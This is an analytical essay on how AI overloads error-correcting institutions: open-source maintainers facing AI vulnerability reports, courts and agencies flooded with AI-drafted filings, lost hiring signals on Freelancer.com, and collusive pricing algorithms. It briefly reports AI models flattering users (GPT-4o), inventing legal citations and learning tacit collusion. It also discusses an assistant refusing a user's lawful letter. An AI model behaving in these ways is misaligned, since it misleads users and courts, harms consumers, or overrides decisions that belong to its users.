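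The models find flaws much faster than people repair them. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports 37,966 findings by 2 November and only 217 fixes. These numbers, from an analysis by the security firm VulnCheck, overstate the gap. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that 217 counts only the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while Anthropic knows of 629 flaws for which maintainers have released a fix. Anthropic (2026) had reported only 5,087 of the findings to maintainers, across 680 projects, so maintainers had fixed about one in eight of those they knew about.

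Checking findings before anyone relies on them is slow too, because people have to do it. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 94.2% of them. Anthropic says many confirmed flaws remain unreported because it lacks the capacity to report them. It sent another 3,225 findings to maintainers without an independent check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything. These reports could be poor. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 and had analysed 34 when Poireault wrote. Nineteen of those were not vulnerabilities. These were ordinary AI errors, and better models would make fewer of them.

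Valid reports also cause strain. According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), maintainers used to get mostly "slop" from language models and now get high-quality reports. In a May post that Willison (2026) quotes, Stenberg agreed that quality had risen, but reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate. Stenberg (2026) explains in *Scrutinize our assessments* and an earlier post that curl cannot ignore real but minor flaws, because someone else will then register them in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Since 26 October, the project has handled minor flaws in the open so that more people can share the work, though Stenberg concedes that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit them.

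More valid reports could lead to fewer repairs. Suppose a maintainer has 40 hours a week and needs two hours to assess a report and six to fix a flaw. If five valid reports arrive, the maintainer can assess and fix all five. If fourteen arrive, assessing them takes 28 hours, which leaves 12 hours, enough for two fixes. The maintainer could stop assessing after the fifth report, but might then miss the worst flaw of the week. In the model of uncorrected errors, AI has raised the share of errors detected (*r*) while lowering the capacity to correct them (*k*).

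This does not mean that software has become less safe, since the flaws were in the code before anyone reported them. Anthropic's scanner also found what Stenberg calls one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in a long time. The overloaded team confirmed it within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 442 catalogued flaws that Anthropic found, of which attackers are known to have exploited two. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and profits from alarm, so it has little reason to understate that figure. *curl on OSS-Scanner* describes how maintainers are adapting by treating more of the far-fetched cases as ordinary bugs.

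AI might also take over more of the repairs. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two leading models of mid-2026 to patch six serious flaws. The models rarely fixed a flaw completely without changing the program's other behaviour, and they often closed only some of the routes an attacker could take. If newer models do better, they could clear much of the backlog. For now, the case shows that useful reports can overload the people who receive them. The resulting harm to users is small and so far mostly potential.

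### Failures that better alignment would and would not prevent

The curl reports contained errors that better models would avoid, but they also created work that better models would not prevent. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues similarly sort seven risks to government and public debate by how each relates to alignment.

| Relation to alignment | Risks |
|---|---|
| Independent of it | Agencies receive more than they can process; false or doubtful claims spread faster than anyone can check them; citizens lose leverage over those in power |
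| Caused by current alignment methods | Public debate draws on a narrower range of ideas; private conversations with AI harden people's beliefs; developers' values enter government along with their models |
| Worsened by the limits of alignment | Nobody can properly audit or contest decisions made with AI |

The risks that they call independent come from cost and scale. Some of their examples are cases of misuse, such as the robocalls in January 2024 that imitated President Biden's voice and reached an estimated 25,000 voters in New Hampshire. A well-aligned model would refuse to make those calls. But their argument does not depend on them, because honest material also takes time to verify, and enough of it would cause the same delay.

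The risks caused by alignment methods support the claim that aligned systems do harm only when the model behaves as its developer intended. Training that rewards safe and helpful answers tends to make a model's answers more alike, so people who consult similar models may bring the same few ideas to a debate. A government that buys a model also gets the values its developer trained into it. The model then works as intended, but voters had no say in those values. Training on users' approval can also teach a model to flatter them, but OpenAI rolled back an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because of this behaviour. A model that flatters against its developer's wishes is misaligned under the definition of per-model alignment, even though an alignment method caused the flattery.

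Auditing is partly an alignment problem. A model's stated reasons for a decision may not be the ones that produced it, and alignment research could improve this. But that research would not help an oversight body that has millions of decisions to review, or one that cannot inspect a model because of trade secrets.

One institution can suffer from all of these at once. In the stove consultation, the million letters are a problem of volume. If the assistants all frame the issue the same way and so overlook the test method, their training has contributed. If the agency then sorts the letters with software that gives misleading reasons for its choices, a limit of current alignment has made things worse. A single yes or no on whether alignment would have prevented the harm would hide these differences.

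### Would a truly aligned system hold back?

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that even a perfectly aligned model would make it easy to overwhelm an agency. A critic can reply that such a model would also care about the agency and would decline to send the letter that finally overloaded it.

To act well as a group, AI systems need information about what the others are doing. Suppose 500 people notice the same fault in a draft rule, and each has an assistant whose only aim is to help the agency get the rule right. One letter would be enough. If every assistant writes, the agency gets 500 letters making the same point, and if every assistant holds back to spare the officials, it gets none. If each assistant instead wrote with a probability of 1%, the agency would get five letters on average, with less than a 1% chance of getting none. But if only 50 people had noticed the fault, the same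 policy would leave a 61% chance that nobody told the agency, and if 50,000 had noticed, it would produce about 500 letters. The assistants all have the same public-spirited goal, but they can still fail because they lack information about how many of them there are, which better goals would not provide.

Even if a model did know the total, it would be unclear whether it had the authority to act on it. Korinek and Balwit point out that a perfect altruist could in theory achieve social alignment, but would become "a dictator" if it misjudged what society wanted or failed to notice that society's wishes had changed. An assistant that refuses to write a householder's letter because the agency is busy makes a decision that the law leaves to the householder. A milder assistant would say that 300 neighbours had already made the same point, and let the user decide. Some users would then drop the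 letter, but others would send it anyway, and in the example of the four letters they would have good reason to.

The critic's argument is stronger when one developer handles enough of the traffic to see the total. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* explains that the company's teams contact software maintainers according to how severe the flaws are and how much work the maintainers already have. But this restraint comes from staff who can see all the reports together, and testing the model in a single exchange would not reveal whether they exercise it.

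A company that holds back can also limit only its own reports. Between 8 September and 2 November, duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from 2 to more than 1,600. According to VulnCheck, this happened because the longer a finding waits, the more likely somebody else is to find and fix the same flaw. Holding back may therefore spare maintainers very little unless the developer's competitors do the same, which would take coordination. Meanwhile, attackers can still exploit any flaw that nobody else has reported.

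## Courts and public agencies: more filings than officials can decide

Courts have fewer ways to cope with overload than software projects do. Volunteers can help repair a program, but only a judge can decide a lawsuit, and a court generally must rule on any properly filed claim.

### How a court finds its mistakes

Suppose a landlord keeps a tenant's $900 deposit and blames her for a burn on the kitchen worktop. No official will look into this unless she files a claim. The landlord then has to answer it, and each side has a reason to look for weaknesses in the other's story. The landlord produces a photograph of the burn, and the tenant points out that it is dated two weeks before she moved in. The judge decides and gives reasons. If the judge overlooked the date, the reasons will probably reveal it, and the tenant can appeal. The appeal court's ruling may become a precedent that later judges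 have to follow in similar cases, so one correction can prevent many further mistakes.

A judge with too many filings to decide can save time by skipping the hearing or writing two lines of reasons instead of two pages. In a housing case, the tenant still gets a decision on schedule, but an appeal court has much less to check. Overload can therefore cause delays or make errors in decisions harder to find, and delays are far easier to measure.

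### Friction and the queue

Filing a case in an American federal court costs $405, and the plaintiff must explain why that court has jurisdiction and state enough facts to make the claim plausible. Shah and Levy (2026) argue in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* that this used to be prohibitively hard for most people without a lawyer. People who go to court without one are called **self-represented litigants**, or "pro se" litigants in American usage. Excluding prisoners' cases, they accounted for about 11% of federal civil cases for two decades, and their share changed little even with the recession after 2008.

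The difficulty of filing stops sound claims as well as hopeless ones, and a barrier that shuts out the poor may not deserve protection. But removing it also affects everyone else waiting for a judge.

Those consequences can be much larger than the growth in cases. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, has a standard formula for a single judge who takes cases in order of arrival, when both the arrivals and the work per case vary at random:

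mean time = 1/(capacity − arrivals)

Capacity is the average number of cases the judge can decide in a month, and the result is the average number of months between a case's arrival and its decision. If the judge can decide 100 cases a month and 90 arrive, the average is a tenth of a month, or three days. If 99 arrive, the average is one month. Ten per cent more cases make the wait ten times as long because they take up nine-tenths of the judge's spare time. The judge can catch up after a busy week only by using that time.

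| What changes | Capacity | Arrivals | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 90 | 3 days |
| A tenth more cases arrive | 100 | 99 | 30 days |
| Each case takes a tenth more work | about 91 | 90 | about 30 days |
| A tenth more cases arrive, but clearer filings let the judge decide a tenth more | 110 | 99 | under 3 days |

Longer filings can do as much damage to a court as more filings, and clearer filings can cancel that damage entirely. Predicting how AI will affect a court therefore requires knowing how it changes the number, length and clarity of filings.

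Real courts have many judges, who can take urgent cases first, and the parties' own preparations take up much of the time a lawsuit lasts. The formula also gives a long-run average. A court that starts with a short queue and receives 99 cases a month would need years to reach its average backlog of 99 cases. Long delays could therefore be developing well before they appeared in any statistics.

### More people suing without lawyers

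Shah and Levy examined more than 4.5 million federal civil cases from fiscal year 2005 onwards, along with 46 million docket entries, which record what happens in each case. The share of cases with self-represented litigants was still 11.4% in fiscal 2023, then rose to 14.5% in 2024 and 16.8% in 2025. There were 41,490 such cases in 2025, compared with an average of 23,210 a year up to 2022. The number of cases with lawyers changed little, which suggests that most of the additional self-represented litigants would not otherwise have sued, although some may have dropped their lawyers while other people hired them.

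Plaintiffs account for nearly all of this growth. Those without a lawyer filed about 19,700 cases a year from 2015 to 2022, and 39,167 in 2025. Over the same period, the number of cases in which only the defendant was self-represented fell slightly.

The average case also produces more docket entries, such as motions, responses, orders and hearing dates, most of which need some attention from the court. Self-represented cases used to average 16.9 entries in their first 180 days, but by the second quarter of 2025 they averaged 23.3. Because the number of these cases also grew, their total number of early entries rose by 158% per court. Lawyers seem to be filing more too, as the average for cases with lawyers rose from 18.2 entries to 22.5. Shah and Levy warn of an arms race in which both sides write more and the courts resolve no more disputes. Judges would then be able to decide fewer cases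 while more were being filed.

Shah and Levy used Pangram, a commercial program that detects AI-written text, to check a random sample of 1,600 complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit. The sample had 200 complaints from each year from 2019 to 2026. Pangram flagged only one of the 800 complaints from before 2023. It flagged 1% of those from 2023, 3.5% from 2024, 10.5% from 2025 and 18% from early 2026. The sample also includes complaints by lawyers, and it has too few from self-represented litigants to show how many of them use AI.

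### How much of the rise is due to AI?

Everyone gained access to chatbots at about the same time, so Shah and Levy had no comparison group, and they do not claim to prove that AI caused the rise. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that they still attribute too much of the rise to AI. American household debt had reached $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025, and people who fall behind on their debts get sued and cannot afford lawyers.

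Economic hardship could explain one of Shah and Levy's main pieces of evidence. They found a steep rise in the kinds of cases that people often brought without a lawyer even before AI, such as civil rights and foreclosure, but hardly any rise in patent cases and others that require sustained expertise. We would expect this pattern if chatbots had made simple documents easier to write. But as the Georgetown reply points out, patent holders also tend to be much richer than people who are losing their homes, so hardship would produce the same pattern.

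Financial hardship explains other findings less well. If more people were being sued by their creditors, the number of self-represented defendants would rise, but the growth came from plaintiffs. Cohen-Sasson's *The New Pro Se* analysed about 2.8 million federal filings and found that fee waivers, which courts grant to people who can't afford the filing fee, became less common in self-represented cases. The share with a waiver fell from 42.3% before ChatGPT's release to 35.9% afterwards. If poverty were the main cause, that share should have risen.

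Georgetown Law also points to politics as a cause. By October 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had dropped or scaled back 42 enforcement actions, and the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division had lost 70% of its lawyers, which left more people to sue for themselves. These cutbacks may well have contributed to the increase in 2025, but they cannot explain the jump to 14.5% in fiscal 2024, which ended almost four months before the new administration took office.

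The two sides also disagree about how stable filings were before AI. Georgetown Law reads Shah and Levy's own data as showing an earlier rise, from 10% to 14% of the federal docket between 2008 and 2012. Cohen-Sasson's figures, which start in 2008 and count only self-represented plaintiffs, rise by just 0.08 percentage points a year until late 2022 and by about three points a year after that. The change remains after controls for the pandemic. AI is probably the largest single cause, but nobody has worked out how much of the rise it accounts for.

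Detectors alone can't settle the matter. Georgetown Law objects that the benchmark Shah and Levy cite did not test Pangram on legal text, that detectors tend to mistakenly flag writing by non-native English speakers, and that they miss paraphrased AI text. The test on 800 older complaints partly addresses these objections, because the complaints were legal documents and Pangram wrongly flagged only one. But it doesn't show how much AI writing Pangram missed in the later complaints.

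Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* describes a study of four state courts. The researchers ran one detector on complaints filed in Santa Clara County, California, in 2026, and it flagged from 10% to 98% of the same documents, depending on its settings.

To choose between such answers, the researchers needed documents they knew involved AI, so they used nearly 1,000 filings in which judges had found invented citations. They then estimated what share of new complaints looked more like these filings than like complaints from before ChatGPT. In Santa Clara, the share rose from almost nothing in 2022 to more than a third in 2026. According to Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026), the share rose from 19% to 72% in two years among people without lawyers, and reached about a third among lawyers. The method probably misses some AI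 use, because a complaint that somebody has checked and rewritten may not resemble those of people careless enough to submit invented citations.

KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) notes that state trial courts handle nearly all American cases. There is much less evidence that AI has raised their caseload than that people use it there. State civil filings grew from 11.3 million in 2022 to 12.5 million in 2023, according to Law360's *More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts*, but court administrators don't know whether AI contributed. Contract disputes drove the increase. Many of these are debt-collection suits, and Georgetown Law cites evidence that companies use AI to file such suits in bulk. The new plaintiffs in state courts may therefore include many companies as well as people who previously couldn't afford to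 sue.

### Whether the new cases are weaker

Shah and Levy found little sign that easier filing attracted weaker claims, even though people with strong claims already had more reason to sue. Among self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, judges dismissed about 60% before AI and 63% afterwards. The share that settled rose from 20% to 23%, outright losses fell from 19% to 13%, and outright wins stayed below 1%. Because the number of cases also roughly doubled, settlements rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900, and some of the people who sued presumably received money they would otherwise have gone without.

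Cohen-Sasson's results are less encouraging. Cohen-Sasson examined 12,842 complaints filed by people without lawyers and flagged as possibly AI-written those that combined even sentence lengths, varied vocabulary and words that chatbots overuse. Among finished cases from after ChatGPT's release, judges had dismissed 61.1% of the flagged ones and 53.6% of the others. These figures leave out complaints on standard court forms, where AI writing is harder to spot. The flagged complaints cited more law, about 6.0 citations per thousand words compared with 4.4, but they won no more often. Cohen-Sasson therefore distinguishes access to drafting from access to remedies, since a chatbot can help someone write something that looks like a complaint without improving their chance of winning.

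Part of the gap in dismissals may come from timing. AI use grew throughout the period, so the flagged complaints are more recent on average. Recent cases that have already finished mostly finished quickly, often because a judge dismissed them. Shah and Levy avoided this problem by following every case for the same length of time, and they found a much smaller change. But they compared time periods, so they could have missed a real difference between complaints written with AI and those written without it.

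Judge Braswell and many other judges find AI-assisted cases easier to rule on, according to *How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits* (2026). Braswell still sees errors in some filings but can often follow the arguments better than when litigants write alone, according to The Executive Brief's *AI is supercharging self-filed lawsuits, and courts are scrambling*. American judges have to read self-represented litigants' complaints charitably, which can mean working out what legal claim a confused document might contain. A clear draft saves them that work even if the claim is bad.

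### Invented citations and sheer volume

The best-known problem with AI in court is that models make up cases. By April 2026, Damien Charlotin of the business school HEC Paris had counted more than 1,200 times that courts worldwide had sanctioned people for using incorrect AI-generated information. About 800 of these were in the United States, and a lawyer in Oregon had to pay $109,700, according to OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026).

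This is a fault in the models, and courts can catch some of it automatically. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* explains that a database search will show when a cited case doesn't exist or a citation belongs to a different case. Misquotations and misreadings of real cases are harder to catch, because the filing has to be compared with the original opinion. Dan Ho, one of the Stanford researchers, worries about arguments that cite real cases and still don't deserve a court's trust. Better models should reduce all of these problems, but courts would still have to read the correct filings.

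In an October 2026 ruling, Justice Susan Griffin of the British Columbia Court of Appeal described judges as "a limited human resource" and objected to a growing number of filings that are long, irrelevant and sometimes incomprehensible. A self-represented party had told her that he had relied on AI (Mach, 2026, *Courts ‘cannot provide an unlimited audience’ to AI filings*), but she did not identify any particular AI error in the submissions.

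Even this complaint is mostly about quality. An assistant that understood the law would have told users which arguments were irrelevant, and many would have left them out. The part of the problem that would remain even with aligned assistants is relevant, well-written arguments that are too numerous for judges to consider properly. Nobody has measured how large that part is. The extra settlements suggest that at least some of the new cases had merit, but the high dismissal rate suggests that a better assistant would have advised many people not to sue.

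Courts have mostly responded by threatening or punishing individuals. Hamilton, on the Canadian law blog ABlawg, reports that in *Reddy v Saroya* the Alberta Court of Appeal warned self-represented litigants to expect no leniency if they ignore the courts' 2023 notice on AI-assisted submissions. The court said judges may strike out their documents or make them pay costs. In the United States, the news site TechRound counts at least 24 self-represented litigants who have had to pay penalties for their use of AI since the second half of 2023. A judge fined one of them, a plaintiff in Illinois, $1,500 for citing invented cases.

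Such penalties may make people check their citations, but they don't reduce the number of accurate filings. Courts can also order a persistent litigant to ask permission before filing again, but that would miss most newcomers. Plaintiffs who had not appeared in the sample before filed 79.4% of the complaints Cohen-Sasson flagged, compared with 70.2% of the others.

Griffin writes in the ruling that judges will not always be able to explain at length why an AI-generated argument is baseless, which suggests shorter explanations as another way to save time. A short explanation does little harm if the argument really is baseless. But if the judge has misread it, an appeal court will lack the explanation it needs to notice the mistake.

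### Longer complaints to public bodies

Public agencies face a similar problem, usually with less formal procedures for handling it. BriefTea's *AI Emails Are Clogging UK Councils And MP Inboxes* summarizes a Guardian report from November 2026 on what people in Britain now call "AI clog". Local government lawyers say that complaints that once ran to two pages are often ten times longer, and some reach 200. *AI-assisted emails to council adding to ‘volume and complexity’ of staff workload* (Thomas, 2026) reports that Newport City Council, in Wales, describes a "wave" of AI-assisted comments and complaints that is "only growing".

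According to 凤凰网's *AI投诉挤爆英国公共机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Guardian report, about half of the emails that reach one MP's office now involve AI to some degree. The Information Commissioner's Office, which oversees the right to request information from public bodies, finds that AI-written requests are often long and repetitive, so staff struggle to work out what the applicant wants. Some cite foreign court cases that have no force in Britain. Staff cannot simply throw these letters away, because any of them may contain a real grievance.

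Transport for London received a record 4,769 information requests in 2025–26, only 5% more than its previous peak. If other bodies are like it, much of their extra work comes from the length of what people send, which is easier to control than the number of submissions. Some bodies have set word limits or required a template, and a word limit does little harm to someone with a genuine complaint. But a word limit would not have helped the environmental agency in the stove consultation, where every letter was already a single page.

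Complaints to Britain's housing ombudsman rose from 2,600 in 2022 to just over 7,000 in 2025, according to *Агенти штучного інтелекту завалюють державні служби своїми запитами* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report on research by Schmitz and colleagues. Complaints to the American Consumer Financial Protection Bureau rose fivefold over the same period. AI may not have caused either rise, but the link is more direct in Germany, where the caseload of some social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, grew by 55% in 2025. Schmitz and colleagues report that these courts attribute most of the growth to AI-generated claims, though this is the courts' judgment rather than a measurement.

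Schmitz and colleagues expect the greatest near-term risk in services that offer people money but are complicated to use. Many people with valid claims never apply because of the paperwork, so an assistant that handles it can bring them all in at once. The quickest way for agencies to respond is to make filing harder again. The Australian government, for example, has considered reintroducing fees for freedom-of-information requests. Such fees apply regardless of a request's merit, and they deter people with little money most.

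Shah and Levy fear that plaintiffs can now sue the federal government more cheaply while responding costs the government as much as before. They list immigration and benefit appeals among the categories with the largest increases. But Cohen-Sasson found that the self-represented share of both immigration and Social Security cases fell. Both could be right if cases with lawyers grew faster than self-represented ones. Still, the smaller share is a reason to doubt that AI-assisted plaintiffs are the main source of pressure in these cases.

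### Whether the delays have arrived

Shah and Levy found that the American federal courts had not slowed down by the end of 2025, and they describe the courts as "not yet visibly buckling". The courts resolved about the same share of self-represented cases within 180 days as they had before the pandemic. The results were similar over 90 days and over a year, and cases with lawyers did not take longer either.

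Elsewhere, the evidence for delays is mainly what people in the system say. TechRadar's *‘Everyone's got a free lawyer'* reports that AI is contributing to backlogs in British courts and public bodies, and that many public servants blame chatbots for their growing workload. A Vancouver lawyer Mach interviewed says British Columbia already has too few judges for the applications it receives every day, and that AI could be one cause among several. These accounts are plausible, but they don't include waiting times from before and after people began using AI.

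The federal result is surprising if the courts were already near capacity. Total civil filings in 2025 were about 14% above their 2005 to 2022 average. That increase would have pushed a court running at 90% of capacity past 100%, and its backlog would have grown every month. Either the courts had more spare capacity than that, or they found ways to handle more cases. The number of self-represented cases that ended within 180 days rose from about 2,000 a quarter to more than 4,000, even though only Congress can create new permanent judgeships.

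Clearer filings may have saved some time, as Braswell's experience suggests, and judges and their clerks may have worked longer hours. AI probably did not write many of the decisions, because judicial guidance forbids judges to draft opinions with it. *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* (Saxena, 2026) does report that more than 60% of federal judges have tried AI at least once. It may also be too early for delays to show. The jump in docket activity began only in 2025, and Shah and Levy could follow cases for 180 days only if they were filed by about July of that year.

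Judges may now be giving each case less attention. A judge who used to spend six hours on a self-represented case and now spends four can close every case on time. The shares of dismissals and settlements might hardly change, because most such cases fail anyway. But the judge would be more likely to miss a detail such as the date on a landlord's photograph. Statistics on how long cases take and how they end don't show whether the judge was less careful or saved two hours because the filings were easier to read. To find out, other judges would have to decide a random sample of the closed cases again, without knowing the first result.

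## Markets: weaker signals about quality and weaker price competition

Markets depend on people who correct errors because they gain by it. A court's mistake stands until another judge reviews the case, but nobody has the job of reviewing the price of bread or an employer's choice of programmer.

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in his 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that prices carry knowledge that no single person has. When a mine closes and tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and canneries on another continent use less of it without knowing why the price rose. Prices can also be wrong, but competition can correct them. If a bakery charges far more than its bread costs to make, a rival can win its customers by charging less. If it has no rival, its profits give somebody a reason to open a competing bakery.

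Buyers also have to judge quality. They often can't see it before they pay, so they rely on **signals**, observable things that cost some people more to produce than others. For example, a ten-year guarantee costs the maker of a bad oven much more than the maker of a good one. AI systems can weaken both signals and undercutting while doing exactly what their users ask.

### What a tailored application tells an employer

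In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained how a degree can signal ability to employers, who can't observe ability directly. If able people find a degree easier to get, it identifies them even if they learned nothing useful along the way. An application written for a particular job can identify able applicants in the same way.

Suppose that able workers produce 100 for an employer, other workers produce 60, and there are equal numbers of each. Writing a tailored application takes an able worker time and effort worth 10, because she quickly sees what the job requires. It takes any other worker time and effort worth 50. Employers compete for staff, so they pay each worker what they expect that worker to produce, which is 100 with a tailored application and 60 without one. After subtracting the effort, an able worker who sends one gains 90, which is more than the 60 she would get without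 it. Any other worker who sent one would gain only 50, which is less than 60. Only the able workers therefore send them, and the employers' expectations are correct.

Then an AI assistant cuts the cost of a tailored application to 1 for everybody. The other workers could now keep 99 by sending one, so they all do. Employers can no longer tell the two groups apart, so they can only pay everyone the average, 80.

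| | Cost to able workers | Cost to others | Who sends one | Able workers keep | Others keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10 | 50 | Able workers | 90 | 60 |
| With AI | 1 | 1 | Everyone | 79 | 79 |

Applications can still signal ability when they become easier to write. The signal works as long as an application costs able workers less than 40, the difference in pay, and costs the others more than 40. An assistant that lowered the cost to 5 for able workers and 45 for the others would save the able workers effort without misleading anyone, because the others would still not find an application worth sending.

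Losing the signal isn't always bad. In this example, it affected only how much each worker was paid. Without it, a pair with one worker of each kind still produces 160 and spends 2 on applications instead of 10. The loss matters more when employers use the signal to choose whom to hire. An employer with one vacancy and one applicant of each kind used to hire the able one and get 100, but now has to guess and gets 80 on average. Able workers may also leave. If they could earn 85 elsewhere, they would have stayed for 90 but won't stay for 79, leaving employers with workers who produce 60.

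Every sentence in these applications could be true, but employers learned about ability from the effort behind an application, so checking the text for accuracy would not restore that information. In one AI-assisted letter in the Freelancer.com data, however, the applicant claims to have looked at the employer's website. If that was false, part of the harm was ordinary dishonesty.

### Two studies of Freelancer.com

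On Freelancer.com, employers post short jobs, and freelancers bid for them with an asking price and a written proposal. In April 2023 the site gave members on certain paid plans a button that writes a proposal from the job description and the freelancer's profile. Employers can't see who has used it.

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 small coding jobs from January 2021 to July 2024. They used a language model to score more than 1.6 million of the proposals on nine criteria, such as whether the writer understood the task, and gave tailoring the most weight. Before ChatGPT came out, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between proposals) helped a freelancer as much as bidding $26 less, when bids ranged from $30 to $250.

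Employers had good reason to value tailored proposals. Freelancers spent about a minute and a half on an average proposal, but when the same person spent longer, the score went up. Those who spent longer were also more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Employers paid extra for tailoring, but Galdin and Silbert found no detectable premium for general qualities such as correct grammar and a professional tone. This suggests that the proposals did not mainly reveal who wrote good English. If they had, losing the signal would have been fairer to everyone else.

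By spring 2024, a typical difference in score was worth only about $15, and the score no longer predicted whether the job would go well. Proposals written with the site's AI tool scored 11.9 out of 18 on average, compared with 5.2 for proposals from before ChatGPT. Among the proposals written with the tool, those that took more time tended to score lower.

To isolate the effect on hiring, Galdin and Silbert modeled the freelance market as it was before ChatGPT, then removed the signal. In this simulation, employers hired freelancers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Abler freelancers tended to have higher costs, so they couldn't make up for the lost signal by charging less. Average wages fell by 5%. Employers were about as well off as before, because they got weaker workers but paid less, and the total gain to workers and employers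 fell by only 1%. The simulation removes the signal completely and includes no replacement for it, so its results are closer to a worst case than to a measurement of what AI has done.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2026), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the launch of the tool using 5.8 million bids on about 114,000 jobs in web programming and internet marketing from January to September 2023. Only some plans included the tool, so they could compare 3,853 freelancers who had access with 14,395 who didn't. They measured tailoring by how closely the keywords in a proposal matched those in the job description. Access made proposals more tailored, especially for people who had previously written generic ones. It may also have increased callbacks, in which an employer contacts an applicant to talk, by about 5%, but that result did not hold up well under further checks.

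After the launch, the link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 52%, and the link between tailoring and job offers disappeared. The drop began within a month. It was about 51% among employers who had hired on the site before and 29% among those who hadn't, perhaps because experienced employers noticed that the proposals had changed.

The link between tailoring and callbacks fell by 70% for proposals written with the tool, but it also fell by 36% for those written without it. Some of the proposals written without the tool may have been written with ChatGPT, whose newer model, GPT-4, had been released a month earlier. Even so, freelancers who still tailored their own proposals probably got less credit for it because others could use the tool to do the same. Testing the tool on a single proposal would not have revealed this effect.

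### Whether work histories can replace the signal

As employers gave less weight to tailoring, they gave more to past work. The link between callbacks and a freelancer's reputation score, which the site calculates from earlier jobs and reviews, became 22% stronger. In Merton's terms, employers quickly found a functional alternative that no one had designed.

Cui and colleagues also found no change in the share of jobs that led to an interview, a hire or a completed project, or in what freelancers asked for and earned. The steady hiring rate is only weak evidence that the market compensated for the weaker signal, because even in Galdin and Silbert's simulation, where the signal is lost completely, the rate falls only from 40.9% to 40.2%. The steady wages and completion rates are better evidence. But the data end about five months after the launch, when tailoring still had roughly half its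 old influence on callbacks.

Past work may also be a poor guide to ability. Galdin and Silbert estimate that everything employers could easily see about freelancers, including reputation and country, explained only about 3% of the differences in ability that proposals revealed. If that is right, employers have replaced one signal with another that is harder to fake but less informative.

Newcomers are the most likely to lose, because they have no history to show. Before ChatGPT, 71% of the freelancers in Galdin and Silbert's data had never won a job on the site when they applied. A good proposal was one of the few ways they could compete with people who had dozens of reviews. In the worked example, an able newcomer who could earn 85 elsewhere would no longer apply, so employers would never find out what she could do. Cui and colleagues present the harm to newcomers as a possible consequence,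 not a finding. They point out that Freelancer.com has unusually rich records of past work. Someone applying for a first job or to a college has much less evidence to offer in place of an essay.

New signals of quality may come from work the tool doesn't do, such as editing its drafts. Freelancers submitted more than 75% of the AI-written proposals within a minute of clicking the button to generate them. A given freelancer's chance of getting a job was 0.29 percentage points higher when they spent about three minutes longer on the proposal, a large difference given the average of 0.44%. The extra editing may not have caused this, because freelancers probably spend more time on proposals for jobs that suit them. Galdin and Silbert suggest that employers could also use short trial jobs or tests that applicants can't game with AI. Tr jobs would help able newcomers most, but employers would have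 to pay for them.

Making writing easier can help or harm a market, depending on why people write. Galdin and Silbert expect AI to improve matching when applicants mainly want to explain what kind of work they want. In a crowded market, applicants mainly want to beat each other. The average job in Galdin and Silbert's data drew 29 applications before ChatGPT and 63 afterwards, while the number that employers seriously considered rose only from about 12 to 17. AI may not explain all of that growth. Cui and colleagues saw no large increase in applications after the tool's launch, possibly because the site limits how many bids each member can send.

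### Why a seller might not undercut

Even buyers who can judge quality perfectly need sellers to compete on price. Suppose a town has two petrol stations. At the competitive price, each earns €100 a day. If both charge more, each earns €150. A station that undercuts its rival takes most of the rival's customers and earns €250 a day until the rival responds.

If the rival responds the next day and both then stay at the competitive price, the station that cut its price gains €100 on the first day and loses €50 on every day after that, so the gain is gone by the end of the third day. If both owners look further ahead than that, neither will cut the price. Economists call this **tacit collusion**. Sellers keep prices high without any agreement because each expects a price cut to start a price war.

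The gain from undercutting depends heavily on how quickly the rival responds. If the rival took ten days to notice, the station would gain €1,000 by undercutting, and twenty days of low prices would wipe that out. If the rival's software responded within an hour, the gain would be about €4. Slow reactions were a friction that made undercutting worthwhile. Software that tracks competitors closely serves its owner well, but it also removes the other station's reason to cut its price.

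Two owners can do all of this without AI by reading each other's signs. AI could make tacit collusion more common by monitoring more rivals, reacting faster and learning on its own that price wars are unprofitable.

### Pricing programs that learn to keep prices high

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple programs could learn this by trial and error. The programs used Q-learning, a method that stores an estimate of how profitable each price is in each situation. After every round, a program updates the estimate for the price it has just charged:

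new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit now + δ × best estimate for the next situation)

Here α sets how quickly new experience replaces old, and δ sets how much future profit counts. In the main experiments, δ was 0.95. The situation was the prices both firms had charged in the previous round. The programs could not communicate, and nobody told them to collude.

Over a wide range of settings, the programs' profits were 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. The programs had also learned to punish a rival's price cut by charging low prices for a while, after which both firms gradually returned to the old level. Programs that gave no weight to future profits or had no memory priced almost competitively, which suggests that the threat of punishment kept prices high.

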